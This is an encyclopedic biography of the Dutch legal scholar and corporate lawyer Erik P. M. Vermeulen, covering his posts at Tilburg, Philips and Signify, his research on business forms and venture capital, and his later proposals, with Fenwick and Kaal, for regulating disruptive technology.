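# Erik P. M. Vermeulen: Tilburg business law professor and corporate counsel

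## Career at Tilburg University, Philips and Signify

Erik P. M. Vermeulen is Professor of Business and Financial Law at Tilburg University in the Netherlands and a lawyer at Signify, the lighting company that used to belong to Philips. For most of his career he wrote about how companies organise themselves and how young ones raise money. From 2016, often with the legal scholars Mark Fenwick and Wulf Kaal, he studied how lawmakers should deal with technologies, including AI, that change faster than statutes do. Two other lawyers in the Netherlands have almost the same name: Erik Vermeulen, a banking lawyer at NautaDutilh, and Eric Vermeulen, a tax lawyer at AKD.

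At Signify, Vermeulen is in-house counsel, a lawyer employed by the company he advises. His main field, both there and at the university, is corporate governance, the rules and practices by which owners and boards direct a company and hold its managers to account. He has also worked in both places on venture capital, which is money invested in young companies in return for a share of ownership. Large established companies sometimes invest this way too, as Philips did.

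### The split of Philips

Vermeulen's employer split and changed its name while he worked there, which accounts for most of the confusion in his biographies. Philips, founded in Eindhoven in 1891, long made lamps alongside its other products. It then decided to split into two companies and, according to Philips (2018), the lighting business was listed separately on the Amsterdam stock exchange in 2016 as Philips Lighting. On 16 May 2018, Philips Lighting renamed itself Signify. Its lamps kept the Philips brand under a licence from the former parent, and Signify (2018) expected to finish the company's name change, country by country, by the beginning of 2019. At the time, it had about 32,000 employees in more than 70 countries.

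The company took the name Signify in May 2018, after only about two years as a separate listed company called Philips Lighting. These dates help show when Vermeulen's biographies were written, since hardly any of them are dated.

### University posts

Vermeulen has the Dutch title *mr.*, which is used by people with a Dutch law degree. The public record does not show where or when he earned that degree, and his university and company biographies all omit these details. He presumably had it by 1998, when he started as a company lawyer. He received his doctorate on 2 June 2003, after almost five years at Philips, for a thesis on the legal forms businesses can take.

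Vermeulen became a professor within two years of his doctorate. The author note in *Network effects and regulatory competition* (Vermeulen, 2005), a discussion paper on partnership law, lists him as "Professor of Law and Management" at Tilburg's law faculty. He was also a fellow of the university's Center for Company Law and of the Tilburg Law and Economics Center (TILEC). The same note lists his job at Philips.

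His present title is harder to date. An undated biography in Tilburg University's research portal, an online register of staff publications and outside activities, describes him as Professor of Business and Financial Law and director of the International Business Law programme. The most recent doctoral student on the accompanying list started in 2012, so the biography probably dates from that year or soon after. According to the same list, he was second supervisor of one doctoral candidate from 2006 and principal supervisor of another from 2007.

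The Dutch text of TIAS's *Prof.mr. Erik Vermeulen*, a biography from roughly the same period on the website of a business school where he regularly teaches, divides his chair into two professorships, one in business law at Tilburg Law School and one in financial market regulation at TILEC. He also chairs the business law department and "coordinates" the master's programme in International Business Law, which the portal describes him as directing. These are probably two descriptions of the same position. The Dutch page's heading, "Professor of Business & Financial Law", seems to combine the two professorships.

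Tilburg University's staff page, *Erik Vermeulen*, is the most recent of the university biographies and lists publications up to 2023. He is a full professor in the department of Private, Business and Labour Law and still runs the International Business Law programme. His teaching has shifted. The older portal biography gives corporate governance and venture capital as the common themes of his lectures, while the staff page lists business organisations, innovation and finance, as well as law and technology.

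In a 2019 interview with the Dutch notaries' magazine *Notariaat Magazine*, titled *De notaris als storyteller en architect*, Vermeulen said he spent less and less time explaining how to structure a private limited company, since students could get that from a book or Google. Instead, he had them invent a start-up, pitch it and make a video. He had also given up his earlier view that lawyers should learn to write code. He said that programming languages change too fast for anyone who does not use them daily, and that lawyers would do better to copy programmers' habit of breaking a problem into smaller ones.

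Abroad, he has taught in Belgium, Colombia, Israel and Japan. The Japanese post, at Kyushu University in Fukuoka, matters most for his later work because Mark Fenwick teaches there. The dates of that post are unclear. The Dutch TIAS biography lists the visiting professorship as a past position, along with a visiting chair at Ghent University. The English text of TIAS's *Prof.mr. Erik Vermeulen*, which is several years newer, lists him as a current visiting professor at Kyushu, so either he went back or the appointment never fully lapsed.

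### Company posts

Tilburg University's research portal entry *Functie bij : Philips International BV (Legal Counsel Philips International BV)* ("functie bij" means "post at") lists Vermeulen as legal counsel in 1998 at Philips International, a company within the Philips group. The portal's 2005 entry, *Functie bij : Philips International BV (Senior Legal Counsel)*, lists the more senior title. His discussion paper from that year gives his title as "Legal Counsel", so either he was promoted during 2005 or he left out "Senior".

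After that, the sources are mostly undated biographies, and the employer's name is the best clue to their age. Besides the research portal and the two TIAS texts, they include a member's page at the European Corporate Governance Institute, a research network (ECGI's *Professor Erik P.M. Vermeulen*), and a contributor's page at an American business research organisation (The Conference Board's *Erik Vermeulen*).

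| Biography | Post at the company | Probable date |
|---|---|---|
| Tilburg University, research portal | Senior Counsel Corporate and Vice President, Philips International | 2012 or soon after |
| TIAS, Dutch text | Vice-president, corporate legal department, Philips International | 2012 to 2016 |
| TIAS, English text | Head of Governance and vice-president, Philips Lighting | 2016 to 2018 |
| ECGI | Head of Governance and vice-president, Philips Lighting | 2017 to 2018 |
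| The Conference Board | Senior Legal Counsel, Signify | After May 2018 |

The ECGI page is probably the later of the two from the Philips Lighting years, because it mentions a board or advisory role at a Dutch healthcare provider, presumably Vivent, whose board he joined in January 2017. His title is plainer in the last row, but no source gives a reason for the change.

One entry in the portal's list of outside positions seems to contradict this. Tilburg University lists Vermeulen as providing "legal support" to Signify, formerly Philips Lighting, from 1 September 1998, with no end date. The company did not take the name Signify until almost twenty years later. Vermeulen likewise told Notariaat Magazine in 2019 that he had been at "the former Philips Lighting, now Signify" for more than twenty years. But the records for 1998 and 2005 and the biography from about 2012 all name Philips International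 as his employer, and the biography says he advised on the structure of the whole Philips group. Most likely, he joined the Philips group on 1 September 1998 and somebody later entered the job under the employer's newest name. He probably moved to the lighting company around the time of the 2016 split, though no record dates the move.

The work is mostly about the group's legal structure. A multinational of this kind is legally a parent company with many subsidiaries, each with its own directors and obligations under local law. Its lawyers have to settle which company owns what and who may sign for each company, and redo the arrangement whenever the group buys or sells a business. The portal biography also lists mergers and acquisitions, corporate finance and securities law, and the English text at TIAS adds joint ventures with foreign companies and partnerships with public bodies. In 2019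 he still described his job as mainly the company's worldwide corporate structure. Separating Philips Lighting from its parent was this sort of job, but none of the biographies mentions that he worked on it.

He also did deals closer to his research. Some were corporate venturing, in which an established company backs or builds young ones. Others were spin-outs, in which a company moves a technology or line of business into a new firm with its own investors. The usual example in his biographies is Philips's investment in a transatlantic healthcare venture capital fund. Philips was the anchor investor, whose large early commitment helps a fund attract other investors, and it used the fund to find innovations outside its own laboratories.

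It is unclear how long his venture capital work lasted. The English TIAS text dates from his time at a lighting company, but it repeats the healthcare example from the older portal biography nearly word for word. The Conference Board later listed only corporate matters, mergers and acquisitions, and reorganisations. He may therefore have gained most of his first-hand experience of venture capital before the split.

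### Advisory and board roles

The venture work led to a seat at the International Venture Club, a network through which venture investors found partners for investments in Europe and buyers for companies they wanted to sell. Vermeulen was a founding member of its council, which decided on membership applications. The club's *Membership Conditions* restricted membership to active venture investors interested in small and medium-sized European technology firms. The intended members included corporate investors that worked with European funds. Philips fits that description, so Vermeulen may well have represented it there.

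His biographies also name many public bodies that he advised, usually without a date or project title. An exception is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which sets widely used standards for corporate governance. Tilburg University records him in 2005 as an OECD expert on the governance of non-listed companies, whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. The biographies describe his work for the European Commission only in general terms, together with his work for the OECD and other clients, as projects on financial and venture capital markets, company law and corporate governance. The Dutch TIAS text adds the stock exchange operator Euronext and advisory work in Japan, Colombia and the United Arab Emirates. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law and the World Bank first appear in the biographies from the Philips Lighting years.

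According to Tilburg University, he was also a member of the Dutch association of company lawyers in 2006. The Dutch TIAS text lists him as a member of the legal committee of EuropeanIssuers, a Brussels association that represents listed companies. By 2019 he was innovation adviser to the Dutch law firm Pels Rijcken, where he worked on how digital technology would affect the firm.

The best documented of these roles is Vermeulen's seat on the supervisory board of Vivent, a care organisation in 's-Hertogenbosch, which he joined on 1 January 2017. There he oversaw executives, whereas at Philips and Signify he advised managers on governance. According to Vivent's annual document for 2023 (Vivent, 2024), he was nominated by the central clients' council, which represents the people who receive care. He sat on the board's quality and remuneration committees. The quality committee met four times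 in 2023 and dealt with complaints, incidents, the rules on involuntary care and the organisation's innovation strategy. The remuneration committee handled the board's role as the chief executive's employer. In the same year, the full board decided to replace Vivent's single executive with two who would share responsibility equally. Vermeulen's second term ended on 31 December 2024.

### Posts in 2026

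As of 2026, public records still list Vermeulen as a professor and director of the International Business Law programme at Tilburg, and as an employee of Signify. The university's staff page confirms the chair. The evidence for Signify is weaker because it is a portal entry with no end date, and the same portal still carries a biography, more than ten years old, that places him at Philips International. The last dated document to list both posts, from Vivent in May 2024, describes him as Senior Legal Counsel at Signify and professor at Tilburg. No later record shows him leaving either post. It is unclear whether he still advises Pels Rijcken or holds a visiting post at Kyushu, as the sources for both are from 2019 or earlier.

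## Research on company law and venture capital

Vermeulen's early research was about the legal forms that private businesses can take. When a business has several owners, its legal form does much to determine who makes decisions, who pays its debts and how an owner can leave. In a traditional partnership, the owners run the firm together and can settle most matters by contract, but they are personally liable for its debts. In a company, they normally risk only the money they put in, but they have to accept more rules that they cannot change.

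His doctoral thesis came out in 2003 as the book *The Evolution of Legal Business Forms in Europe and the United States*. He thought that scholars of partnership law spent too much effort on its history, which goes back to Roman law and medieval merchants, and too little on the economics of how firms organise. He argued that lawmakers should look for the rules that partners would probably have agreed on if bargaining cost nothing, and make these the default rules, which apply unless the partners decide otherwise. Since a family shop and a venture-backed start-up need different things, he wanted the statute to offer several sets of default rules and make it cheap to switch between them.

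In his 2005 paper, Vermeulen called it naive to treat partnership law's centuries of survival as evidence that it works. He thought partnerships were popular mostly because people can form them without paperwork, sometimes without realising it, and because they often have tax advantages. He said that firms with legal advice tended to become companies once the tax advantage disappeared.

He did much of this work with Joseph McCahery, an American-trained lawyer who came to Tilburg in 1997. According to ECGI, McCahery had clerked for a US federal appeals judge and written a doctorate at Warwick on regulatory competition, in which governments compete to offer the rules that businesses prefer. The two published an article in the *European Business Law Review* in 2002, the year before Vermeulen received his doctorate.

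### Lock-in

Most companies are closely held: they have few owners, and their shares are not traded on a stock exchange. They usually take the form of a *besloten vennootschap* in the Netherlands and a GmbH in Germany. Legislators had modelled such forms on the public company. In *Understanding (Un)incorporated Business Forms*, McCahery and Vermeulen (2005) considered this model a poor match. Public company law mainly protects scattered shareholders against managers, but in a firm with three owners, an owner more often needs protection against the other owners. Two can push the third out of management and stop paying dividends, and the third has no market in which to sell the shares.

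Courts tried to fix this by borrowing from partnership law. In *Ebrahimi v Westbourne Galleries*, for example, the House of Lords held that partnership grounds for winding up a business could apply to a company that was in essence a partnership. Vermeulen had reservations about this solution because the borrowed duties were vague and hard for owners to contract out of. He and McCahery also argued that broad duties of loyalty and automatic rights to be bought out did not suit start-ups financed by venture capital.

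Vermeulen argued that lock-in kept legislators from writing a new form. European directives laid down rules on capital and disclosure for public companies, and most national legislatures voluntarily extended them to closely held ones. The form's popularity then reinforced its position. Each additional user meant more court decisions, more standard documents and more lawyers who knew the form, which gave new founders a reason to choose it even if another would have suited them better.

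Lawyers had their own reasons for caution, since competitors can copy a new kind of clause for free and the lawyer's reputation suffers if it fails in court. Small firms would gain most from reform but rarely have the money or organisation to lobby for it. *Traditional and Innovative Approaches to Legal Reform* (McCahery, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2006) adds that notaries also had reason for caution, because in much of continental Europe they must draw up a deed for each new company and could lose fees if a simpler form became popular.

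This lock-in theory is hard to verify because, if most German founders choose the GmbH, they may be stuck with it or they may like it. The theory comes from the economics of technology, where the standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, supposedly an inferior design that won because everybody had already learned it. But McCahery and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, according to other economists, the evidence that the rival keyboard was better is weak.

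### The American hybrids

Vermeulen's model for reform was the American limited liability company, or LLC. It protects all its owners from the firm's debts and lets them arrange its internal affairs about as freely as partners can. Lawyers and accountants for an oil company, Hamilton Brothers, devised it based on a Panamanian form. They then lobbied Wyoming, which passed the first modern LLC statute in 1977.

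Their motive was tax, because an American corporation pays tax on its profits and its shareholders pay again on their dividends, while a partnership's profits and losses go straight onto the partners' own tax returns. At first nobody knew which treatment an LLC would get, and when Florida passed a similar law in 1982, founders set up only two LLCs there in the first year. In 1988 the federal tax authority ruled that an LLC would count as a partnership if it lacked two of four corporate features: limited liability, central management, freely transferable interests and an existence independent of its members. Other states then passed their own LLC laws. Since 1997, LLCs have been able to choose their tax treatment by ticking a box.

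In 2000 Americans registered 415,556 new LLCs, and by 2003 the figure was 702,336, close to that year's 748,951 new corporations. Ribstein (2002), in *The Evolving Partnership*, credited competition between jurisdictions and between business forms for this kind of change, and recommended such competition to Europe. Vermeulen drew heavily on Ribstein's work, but in his own account of the LLC he gives at least as much weight to the tax ruling. The form had been available for eleven years before the ruling, and hardly anyone had used it. A European country that copied the statute without the tax treatment could not count on the same result.

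Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2007), in *The New Business Entities in Evolutionary Perspective*, disputed that the new forms were a kind of partnership. They considered it more basic to ask which creditors can claim which assets. If a partner in a traditional partnership goes bankrupt, that partner's personal creditors can force the firm into liquidation. The new forms protect the firm against this, as a corporation does. If that is the essential feature, the LLC is a corporation with looser internal rules, and a legislature can create a similar form by loosening its company law. France had tried roughly this in 1994 with a simplified company, the SAS, though the SAS still required €37,000 of capital in 2005.

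### A start-up and its investor

The table compares the position of two hypothetical engineers, who start a software business in 2005, under the German and Delaware rules that McCahery and Vermeulen described in 2005 and 2006. The engineers have little cash, but a venture capital fund will buy a minority stake if it gets a veto over major decisions.

| | German GmbH | Delaware LLC |
|---|---|---|
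| Minimum capital | €25,000 | None |
| Formation | Notarial deed, court check, registration and published notice | Certificate filed with the state |
| Investor's veto | Safest in the articles, which are open to the public | In a private agreement between the members |
| Transfer of a stake | Notarial deed | Mainly as the agreement provides |
| Tax on profits | Paid by the company | Passed through to the members |
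| Annual accounts | Public | Private |

In Germany, the parties could write the veto into a private shareholders' agreement, but the statute or the company's articles would probably override that agreement if they conflicted. The parties would therefore have to fit the deal into the articles as far as the law allowed. In Delaware, they could put nearly everything in one agreement, and under the statute courts are to give that agreement the greatest possible effect. American LLC laws also generally let founders contribute work instead of money, which would help two engineers without savings. Early losses would also pass through to the members, who might be able to set them against other income.

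The LLC looks better in almost every row, but McCahery and colleagues mention in a footnote that most high-tech start-ups in the United States were corporations, despite the tax disadvantage. Venture capitalists knew the corporate form and had standard contracts for it.

This fits poorly with the thesis. McCahery and colleagues offer network effects as the explanation, which would mean that investors were locked in even in the country with the widest choice. It seems at least as likely that an investor with dozens of deals values familiar terms more than the freedom to design each deal. Either way, the LLC's growth is weak evidence about what venture-backed firms need. Partnership law mattered more for venture capital funds themselves, because they are usually limited partnerships. Their investors risk only the money they commit, provided they let the fund's managers run it.

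The engineers could also set up an English limited company, which had no minimum capital, and run it from Germany. The European Court of Justice had made this possible in a series of rulings, beginning with *Centros* in 1999, that allowed founders to register a company in one member state and do business only in another. In the first eight months of 2005, founders in Germany registered 3,195 English limited companies and 23,496 GmbHs, or about one for every seven. A noticeable minority therefore chose the English form once it was available, but these figures don't show why the others chose a GmbH.

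German legislators had planned to reduce the GmbH's minimum capital to €10,000, but the plan lapsed after the 2005 election and came back in a new draft in May 2006. McCahery and colleagues doubted that anything more ambitious would follow soon. In 2008 Germany kept the €25,000 minimum for the ordinary GmbH but added a variant that founders could start with one euro. Foreign competition had moved the legislature further than McCahery and colleagues expected. But the new variant was still a modified GmbH, which fits their description of German reform as "patching-up".

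### Would European countries compete?

Vermeulen's remedy for lock-in was competition between legislatures, but he and McCahery were not sure that Europe would get it. In *The Changing Landscape of EU Company Law*, McCahery and Vermeulen (2004) compared the European Union with the United States, where Delaware attracts companies from other states. They saw little prospect of a European Delaware. European law restricted the franchise taxes a state could profit from, and companies that moved their seat could face exit taxes. No member state had a specialist court like Delaware's, and language barriers would deter foreign companies from using one. Member states had in effect settled into not competing for each other's companies. The paper relies on the history of European lawmaking and economic reasoning about incentives, and has no dataset of its own.

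In his 2005 paper, Vermeulen sounded more hopeful and wrote that a pattern of competition was already visible. The difference is partly due to the kinds of firms he had in mind. Large listed companies were hard to move, while start-ups, joint ventures and professional firms could choose a jurisdiction when they were set up. Even so, he concluded that new legal forms for closely held firms were unlikely unless competition became much stronger.

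*The governance of close corporations and partnerships* (McCahery, Raaijmakers and Vermeulen, 2004), published by Oxford University Press, also dealt with closely held firms. It brought together American and European work on what led to the new limited liability forms. McCahery and Vermeulen (2004) contributed a long chapter on Europe, *The Evolution of Closely Held Business Forms in Europe*.

Their 2005 study for the Amsterdam Center for Corporate Finance mostly compares the statutes of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, and uses other people's statistics to show which legal forms were popular. They wanted "delinked" forms, each with its own complete statute, so that courts would not fill gaps with rules meant for public companies.

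One of their cases shows the limits of this method, since comparing statutes can identify burdensome rules but is a poor guide to how much owners mind them. Large accountancy firms in Britain had helped to write a limited liability partnership law for Jersey, and Britain, afraid of losing them, introduced its own version in 2001. McCahery and Vermeulen thought the British version too burdensome for most small businesses, because these partnerships had to publish accounts much as companies do. But more than 75% of the first 600 or so partnerships came from outside the professions for which the form had been designed, which McCahery and Vermeulen called astonishing.

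The 2006 paper was published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute for economic and trade policy, and had two Japanese co-authors, Masato Hisatake of the economy ministry and Jun Saito of Nikon. It ranks countries by how readily they change their company law. Germany is at the resistant end, England is near the middle, and Japan and Singapore are the most adaptable. The ranking is a judgement based on case histories rather than a measurement. Japan's place deserves some caution because it rests on two new business forms, the limited liability partnership and a Japanese version of the LLC, and Hisatake's ministry was responsible for one of them. The 2005 study had been less enthusiastic about both. The partnership had to disclose its finances, and all its partners had to take part in management. The Japanese LLC was taxed as a corporation, so it lacked the tax treatment that had made the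 American LLC popular.

### Company practice and corporate venture capital

Vermeulen was a Philips lawyer throughout these years, but his employer's deals do not appear in the papers. His practical experience is easiest to recognise in the passages on joint ventures, which are businesses that two companies set up and own together. The 2005 paper describes the clauses such partners negotiate, including vetoes, exclusive selling rights, long-term supply and terms of exit, and how lawyers struggle to turn these into articles that continental company law will accept. An in-house lawyer at a multinational would know this sort of problem well. However, Vermeulen cites treatises and economic theory as evidence, so readers cannot tell how often the problem arose or what it cost.

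In 2015 he wrote with Brian Park about corporate venture capital, the subject closest to his own venture work at Philips.

### Technology inside companies

Vermeulen had complained in 2005 that small firms had to live with rules made for public companies. He later came to think that those rules no longer suited many public companies either, including the largest technology companies. In *The End of 'Corporate' Governance*, Fenwick, McCahery and Vermeulen (2019) argued that corporate governance still assumed a hierarchy, with shareholders above a board and the board above managers. They thought this suited platforms badly, because businesses that make money by connecting users with one another depend on people outside the hierarchy, such as sellers, drivers and software developers. They wanted companies to organise themselves more openly around these communities.

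In *Technology and Corporate Governance* (2018), Fenwick and Vermeulen considered AI alongside blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. They expected digital technology to favour flatter, less centralised firms, in which a traditional board would have less to do.

In *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (2020), Luca Enriques and Dirk Zetzsche were sceptical of forecasts that technology would displace boards. They argued that forecasters tend to compare fallible directors with an imagined perfect machine. Somebody still has to choose the software, set its goals and decide what data it gets, and that will usually be the people who already control the company. If managers configure an AI system meant to monitor them, it is not much of a check on them.

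## The turn to regulating technology, with Mark Fenwick and Wulf Kaal

In 2016 Vermeulen turned from the law on how companies organise themselves to the law on what they may build and sell. His new subject was the pacing problem, which is that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. He had complained for years that legislators were slow to give small firms suitable legal forms, and now said they were also slow to accommodate drones, home rentals and online finance. Venture capital, which he knew from Philips, was funding many of the new products.

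His first pieces on the subject came out within two months in 2016. In July, Vermeulen and the American law professor Wulf Kaal circulated *How to Regulate Disruptive Innovation* (2017), which the journal *Jurimetrics* published the next year. On 3 September, Vermeulen posted an essay, *Artificial intelligence, fintech, big data* (2016), on Medium, a website where anyone can publish. Fintech is new technology used to provide financial services, such as online lending. On 4 September, TILEC issued a discussion paper by Mark Fenwick, Kaal and Vermeulen, *Regulation Tomorrow* (2016), which the *American University Business Law Review* published as an article in 2017.

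The article cites the Medium essay throughout, so its footnotes often cite one of its own authors. The discussion paper's keywords include AI among many others, such as Airbnb, Uber, drones and robotics. Vermeulen came to AI as an example of a general problem, and he did not design his proposals specifically for it.

### Kaal and Fenwick

Kaal, who taught at the University of St. Thomas in Minneapolis, contributed most of the theory. In 2013 he had criticised financial regulators, and the scholars who studied them, for making little effort to anticipate crises. He proposed dynamic regulation, his term for continually revising rules as new information comes in. He contrasted it with the usual practice, in which lawmakers wait for something to go wrong, write a rule in response and treat the rule as correct until the next failure.

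In *Dynamic Regulation Via Investment Data as a Remedy for Law's Diminishing Capacity*, a post on the Oxford law faculty's blog, Kaal (2016) explained why he thought the law was falling behind. American agencies now face higher legal and evidentiary hurdles to making a rule, and by the time they finish one, the product it covers may have changed. The two parties block each other's bills, and legislators disagree on how to update old statutes and often act only after a crisis.

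These are mostly reasons why Washington is slow. They apply less well to the Netherlands, where coalitions govern and much of the law on new products comes from Brussels. Kaal also said that innovation was growing exponentially. The post has no measurement of this, but his argument doesn't really depend on it, because if rulemaking has slowed enough, the law will fall behind even when technology advances at a steady pace.

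Fenwick is Professor of International Business Law at Kyushu University. It is harder to tell what he contributed to the joint article, but his other work with Vermeulen gives some idea, because it connects technology to Vermeulen's earlier subject, corporate governance. In September 2016 they wrote *The Car Company of the Future?*, about self-driving cars, with Masato Hisatake, a co-author of the 2006 paper on company law reform. Vermeulen, Fenwick and Hisatake (2016) objected that discussions of corporate governance dwell on compliance and on how to control managers. Fenwick and Vermeulen (2019) were still writing about how digital technology changes the way companies organise themselves in *Corporate Governance in a Networked Age*.

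### What, when and how

Fenwick, Kaal and Vermeulen divided the regulator's task into three questions: what to regulate, when to step in and how to write the rule.

New technologies can be hard to classify. A self-driving car is a vehicle, but it also collects data (they cite an estimate of nearly one gigabyte a second for Google's car) and can be hacked. A transport ministry that treats it only as a vehicle will probably overlook the risks from data collection and hacking.

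Regulation is hard to time because a regulator who acts early knows little about the technology and has to guess. Waiting lets the regulator learn more, but it also gives firms time to gain customers and investors who will resist a change. The regulator also has to choose whether a rule forbids or permits something, and whether it is precise or leaves a lot to judgement.

Regulators often lack the facts that all of this requires. In their abstract, Fenwick, Kaal and Vermeulen describe regulators who think they must choose between "reckless action (regulation without sufficient facts) or paralysis (doing nothing)". They argue that regulators usually choose caution, which protects the status quo and keeps new products off the market.

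They give two different explanations for the shortage of facts. One is that the technology is too new for anyone to have seen its effects. The other, which they take from writing on "post-truth" politics, is that rival experts, some of them for hire, produce too many facts. In 2015, for instance, a San Francisco report blamed Airbnb for the city's housing shortage, and Airbnb disputed it. More time and testing would help with the first problem but much less with the second, since each side could commission another study.

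Courts might get the facts more easily. In *Who Should Regulate Disruptive Technology?*, Kołacz, Quintavalla and Yalnazov point out that the parties to a lawsuit give judges information for free, and conclude that courts are better suited than legislators to regulate technologies with an obvious risk. But a lawsuit normally comes after somebody has been hurt, and Kaal's complaint was that the law reacts too late.

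### The case against caution

*Regulation Tomorrow* also argues against the precautionary principle, which holds that possible serious harm justifies restricting a technology before the harm is proved. In the principle's strong form, the developer has to show a government gatekeeper that the product is safe. Fenwick, Kaal and Vermeulen cite the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who called the principle incoherent because doing nothing is also risky. If a regulator delays a safer pesticide, for example, farmers keep using the old one.

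This is a good objection to a rule that counts only the risks of new things. But it doesn't show that regulators should allow new products by default, because that policy also has risks on both sides. Whether to wait depends on how bad the harm could be and whether anyone could undo it, and a badly run home-rental site and a dangerous virus differ greatly on both counts.

Uber shows how fast a market can change while officials are still deciding. According to the San Francisco transport agency, the average taxi in the city made 1,424 trips a month in March 2012 and 504 by July 2014, a fall of almost two-thirds. The taxi trade therefore had reason to ask for protection, and Fenwick, Kaal and Vermeulen cite work on how small, well-organised groups get more than their share of influence over regulators.

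They also cite Uber's ratings, in which riders and drivers score each other and the company learns who gives consistently poor service. These ratings could replace some of the checks a taxi licence provides. But passengers can only rate what they notice, and few would know whether the driver had adequate insurance.

Consumer demand is a weak guide to policy for the same reason. Fenwick, Kaal and Vermeulen want regulators to do more for people who would like to enjoy a new technology, and Airbnb's guests and hosts clearly wanted the service, but the neighbours had no say. The article's notes cite the economist Dean Baker, who complained that people had to live next to flats with a constant stream of noisy visitors and that other taxpayers had to make up for unpaid tax. Demand shows that the people who pay for a service value it, but it leaves out the harm to everyone else, which is a large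 part of the reason for regulating.

The worry with drones was that business would go elsewhere. Amazon was researching drone deliveries, Walmart planned to use drones to check its warehouse stock and DHL was already delivering with them in Germany. Vermeulen returns here to his old interest in competition between legislatures. He and his co-authors cite the legal scholar Ehud Kamar, who found that European countries had been changing their company law to attract investment. If that applies to drones, a country with unsuitable rules could lose the industry. But a government competing for drone companies also has a reason to play down the noise and the risk of a crash, which residents bear.

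Ruhl, Salzman and colleagues (2017) disagreed that the problem was new. *Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* called recent scholarship on the platform economy "ahistorical". They argued that platforms such as Airbnb and Uber belong to a long series of inventions and management methods, going back to the Model T Ford and beyond, that briefly upset existing businesses. They were not writing about Vermeulen in particular, but their criticism fits the article fairly well. If earlier disruptions were brief and lawmakers eventually coped, regulators can learn from those cases and have less reason to think they need a new kind of lawmaking. The criticism is weaker where a technology keeps changing, because the disruption may not be brief.

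### Investment data

The first of the article's three proposals is to use investment data as a signal of what to regulate and when. Kaal and Vermeulen had developed this idea in their earlier paper, where they wrote that regulators now live in "a world of data, not facts".

A regulator would start with a commercial database of private investments, such as CB Insights or PitchBook, and track how much money goes into each technology. Technologies attracting growing investment would go on a list for attention. The regulator could then look at which firms were getting the money to work out what each technology covers. Kaal thought this would give earlier warning and keep officials from wasting effort on products that never reach the market. He reasoned that start-ups are usually the firms that challenge existing rules, and that there is a record of who invests in them.

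Here the article cites Vermeulen's 2015 work with Brian Park on corporate venture capital. *How to Regulate Disruptive Innovation* draws on more than 77,000 venture capital deals with more than 35,000 American companies between 2005 and 2015.

Kaal's description of investment data as a "proxy for the necessity of regulation" seems too strong. The many deals show where investors expected to make money, which is not the same as where people were likely to get hurt. A food delivery app, for example, can raise far more money than a laboratory working with dangerous microbes. Testing whether investment also indicates danger would require comparing it with a record of accidents, complaints or losses.

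Venture capital data can also miss technologies that companies develop in-house. Google's self-driving car, one of the article's own examples, would not have appeared as a venture capital deal. Kaal was optimistic to think the data could accurately predict the next big thing, since venture investors expect many of the companies they back to fail. The data seems more useful as a list of technologies for officials to study, though they would still need another way to decide which ones are dangerous.

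Some critics would not want regulators to have an early warning. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, tend to provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the resulting rules protect established firms and discourage experiments. Vermeulen and his co-authors also worried that regulators would protect established firms, but they thought better-informed regulators would do so less. Dickinson's history suggests that an early warning may only lead officials to write bad rules sooner.

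### Principles in place of detailed rules

The second proposal is principles-based regulation, which sets general aims and leaves firms to work out how to meet them. A detailed rule might require a drone to stay within its pilot's sight. Such a rule is easy to follow and enforce, but it prevents long-distance deliveries even if somebody invents a drone that can make them safely. A principle might instead require operators to keep the risk to people on the ground low, so a firm could make those deliveries if it had good evidence that they were safe.

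This fits Kaal's dynamic regulation, because officials can change their guidance on a principle more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. Fenwick, Kaal and Vermeulen wanted lawmakers to stop treating rules as final. Others have since made a similar complaint about AI rules. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* criticises the European Union for writing them with an "industrial, linear mindset" when nobody can predict how AI will develop.

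Fenwick, Kaal and Vermeulen acknowledge the drawback that firms may not know what they are allowed to do. This uncertainty matters most for the firms they want to help. A multinational can pay in-house counsel to interpret a vague standard and discuss it with the regulator, while a start-up may learn what the standard means only when it is fined. Principles could therefore favour established companies as well.

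They also depend on firms acting in good faith. Britain's financial regulator had promoted principles before the 2008 financial crisis. In March 2009 its chief executive, Hector Sants, conceded that the approach did not work with people who had no principles.

### The regulatory sandbox

Their third proposal, the regulatory sandbox, is a response to the uncertainty. In a sandbox, a regulator lets firms test a product on real customers under relaxed rules and agreed safeguards. Their model comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain and set out its plans in 2015. The FCA had looked at which rules it could relax and by how much, what protection customers would need, and how much freedom European law left it.

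Suppose a start-up has designed a new kind of online loan. Normally it would need full authorisation before it could lend, which is slow and expensive for a firm that doesn't yet know whether its product works. In the sandbox it gets a restricted authorisation that covers only the test. The firm and the regulator agree on how long the test will run, usually three to six months, and on enough customers to produce useful data. The firm has to tell these customers that they are part of a test, and it has to agree on safeguards with the regulator. At the end both sides have new evidence, and the firm has a better idea of what the regulator will accept.

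This is the strongest of the three proposals, because it deals directly with the shortage of facts. It also answers the objection about vague principles, at least for firms that are admitted. Other firms still face the vague principle, and may have to compete with a rival that has had months of advice from the regulator.

A short test will miss slow harms and rare ones. If the start-up's loans run for three years, most borrowers who are going to default will not have done so after six months. If a fault in the product ruins one customer in 10,000 each year, a six-month test with 500 customers has only about a 1 in 40 chance of finding a case. The regulator might take the absence of cases as good news, even though the fault would ruin about 100 people a year if the product had a million customers.

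The sandbox is also difficult to move from finance to drones or home rentals because it can affect people who aren't customers. A borrower can read the warning and decline the loan, but people who live under a drone's flight path cannot opt out of the test. The FCA's safeguards mainly protect customers, so a sandbox for drones would need others, such as insurance for bystanders or a vote by the town. Without them, it would repeat the problem with consumer demand.

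Allen (2025) disagrees more fundamentally with this way of thinking. In *Fintech and Techno-Solutionism*, Allen argues that techno-solutionism, the belief that engineering can fix complicated social problems, makes it harder for financial regulators to protect the public from fintech's harms. The 2017 article starts from the view that useful products reach people too slowly, so it is mostly about how to speed them up. Allen questions whether the products solve the problem at all. A sandbox can show that customers repay a new kind of loan, but someone still has to ask whether higher wages or a cheaper bank account would have helped them more.

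### Governance Tomorrow

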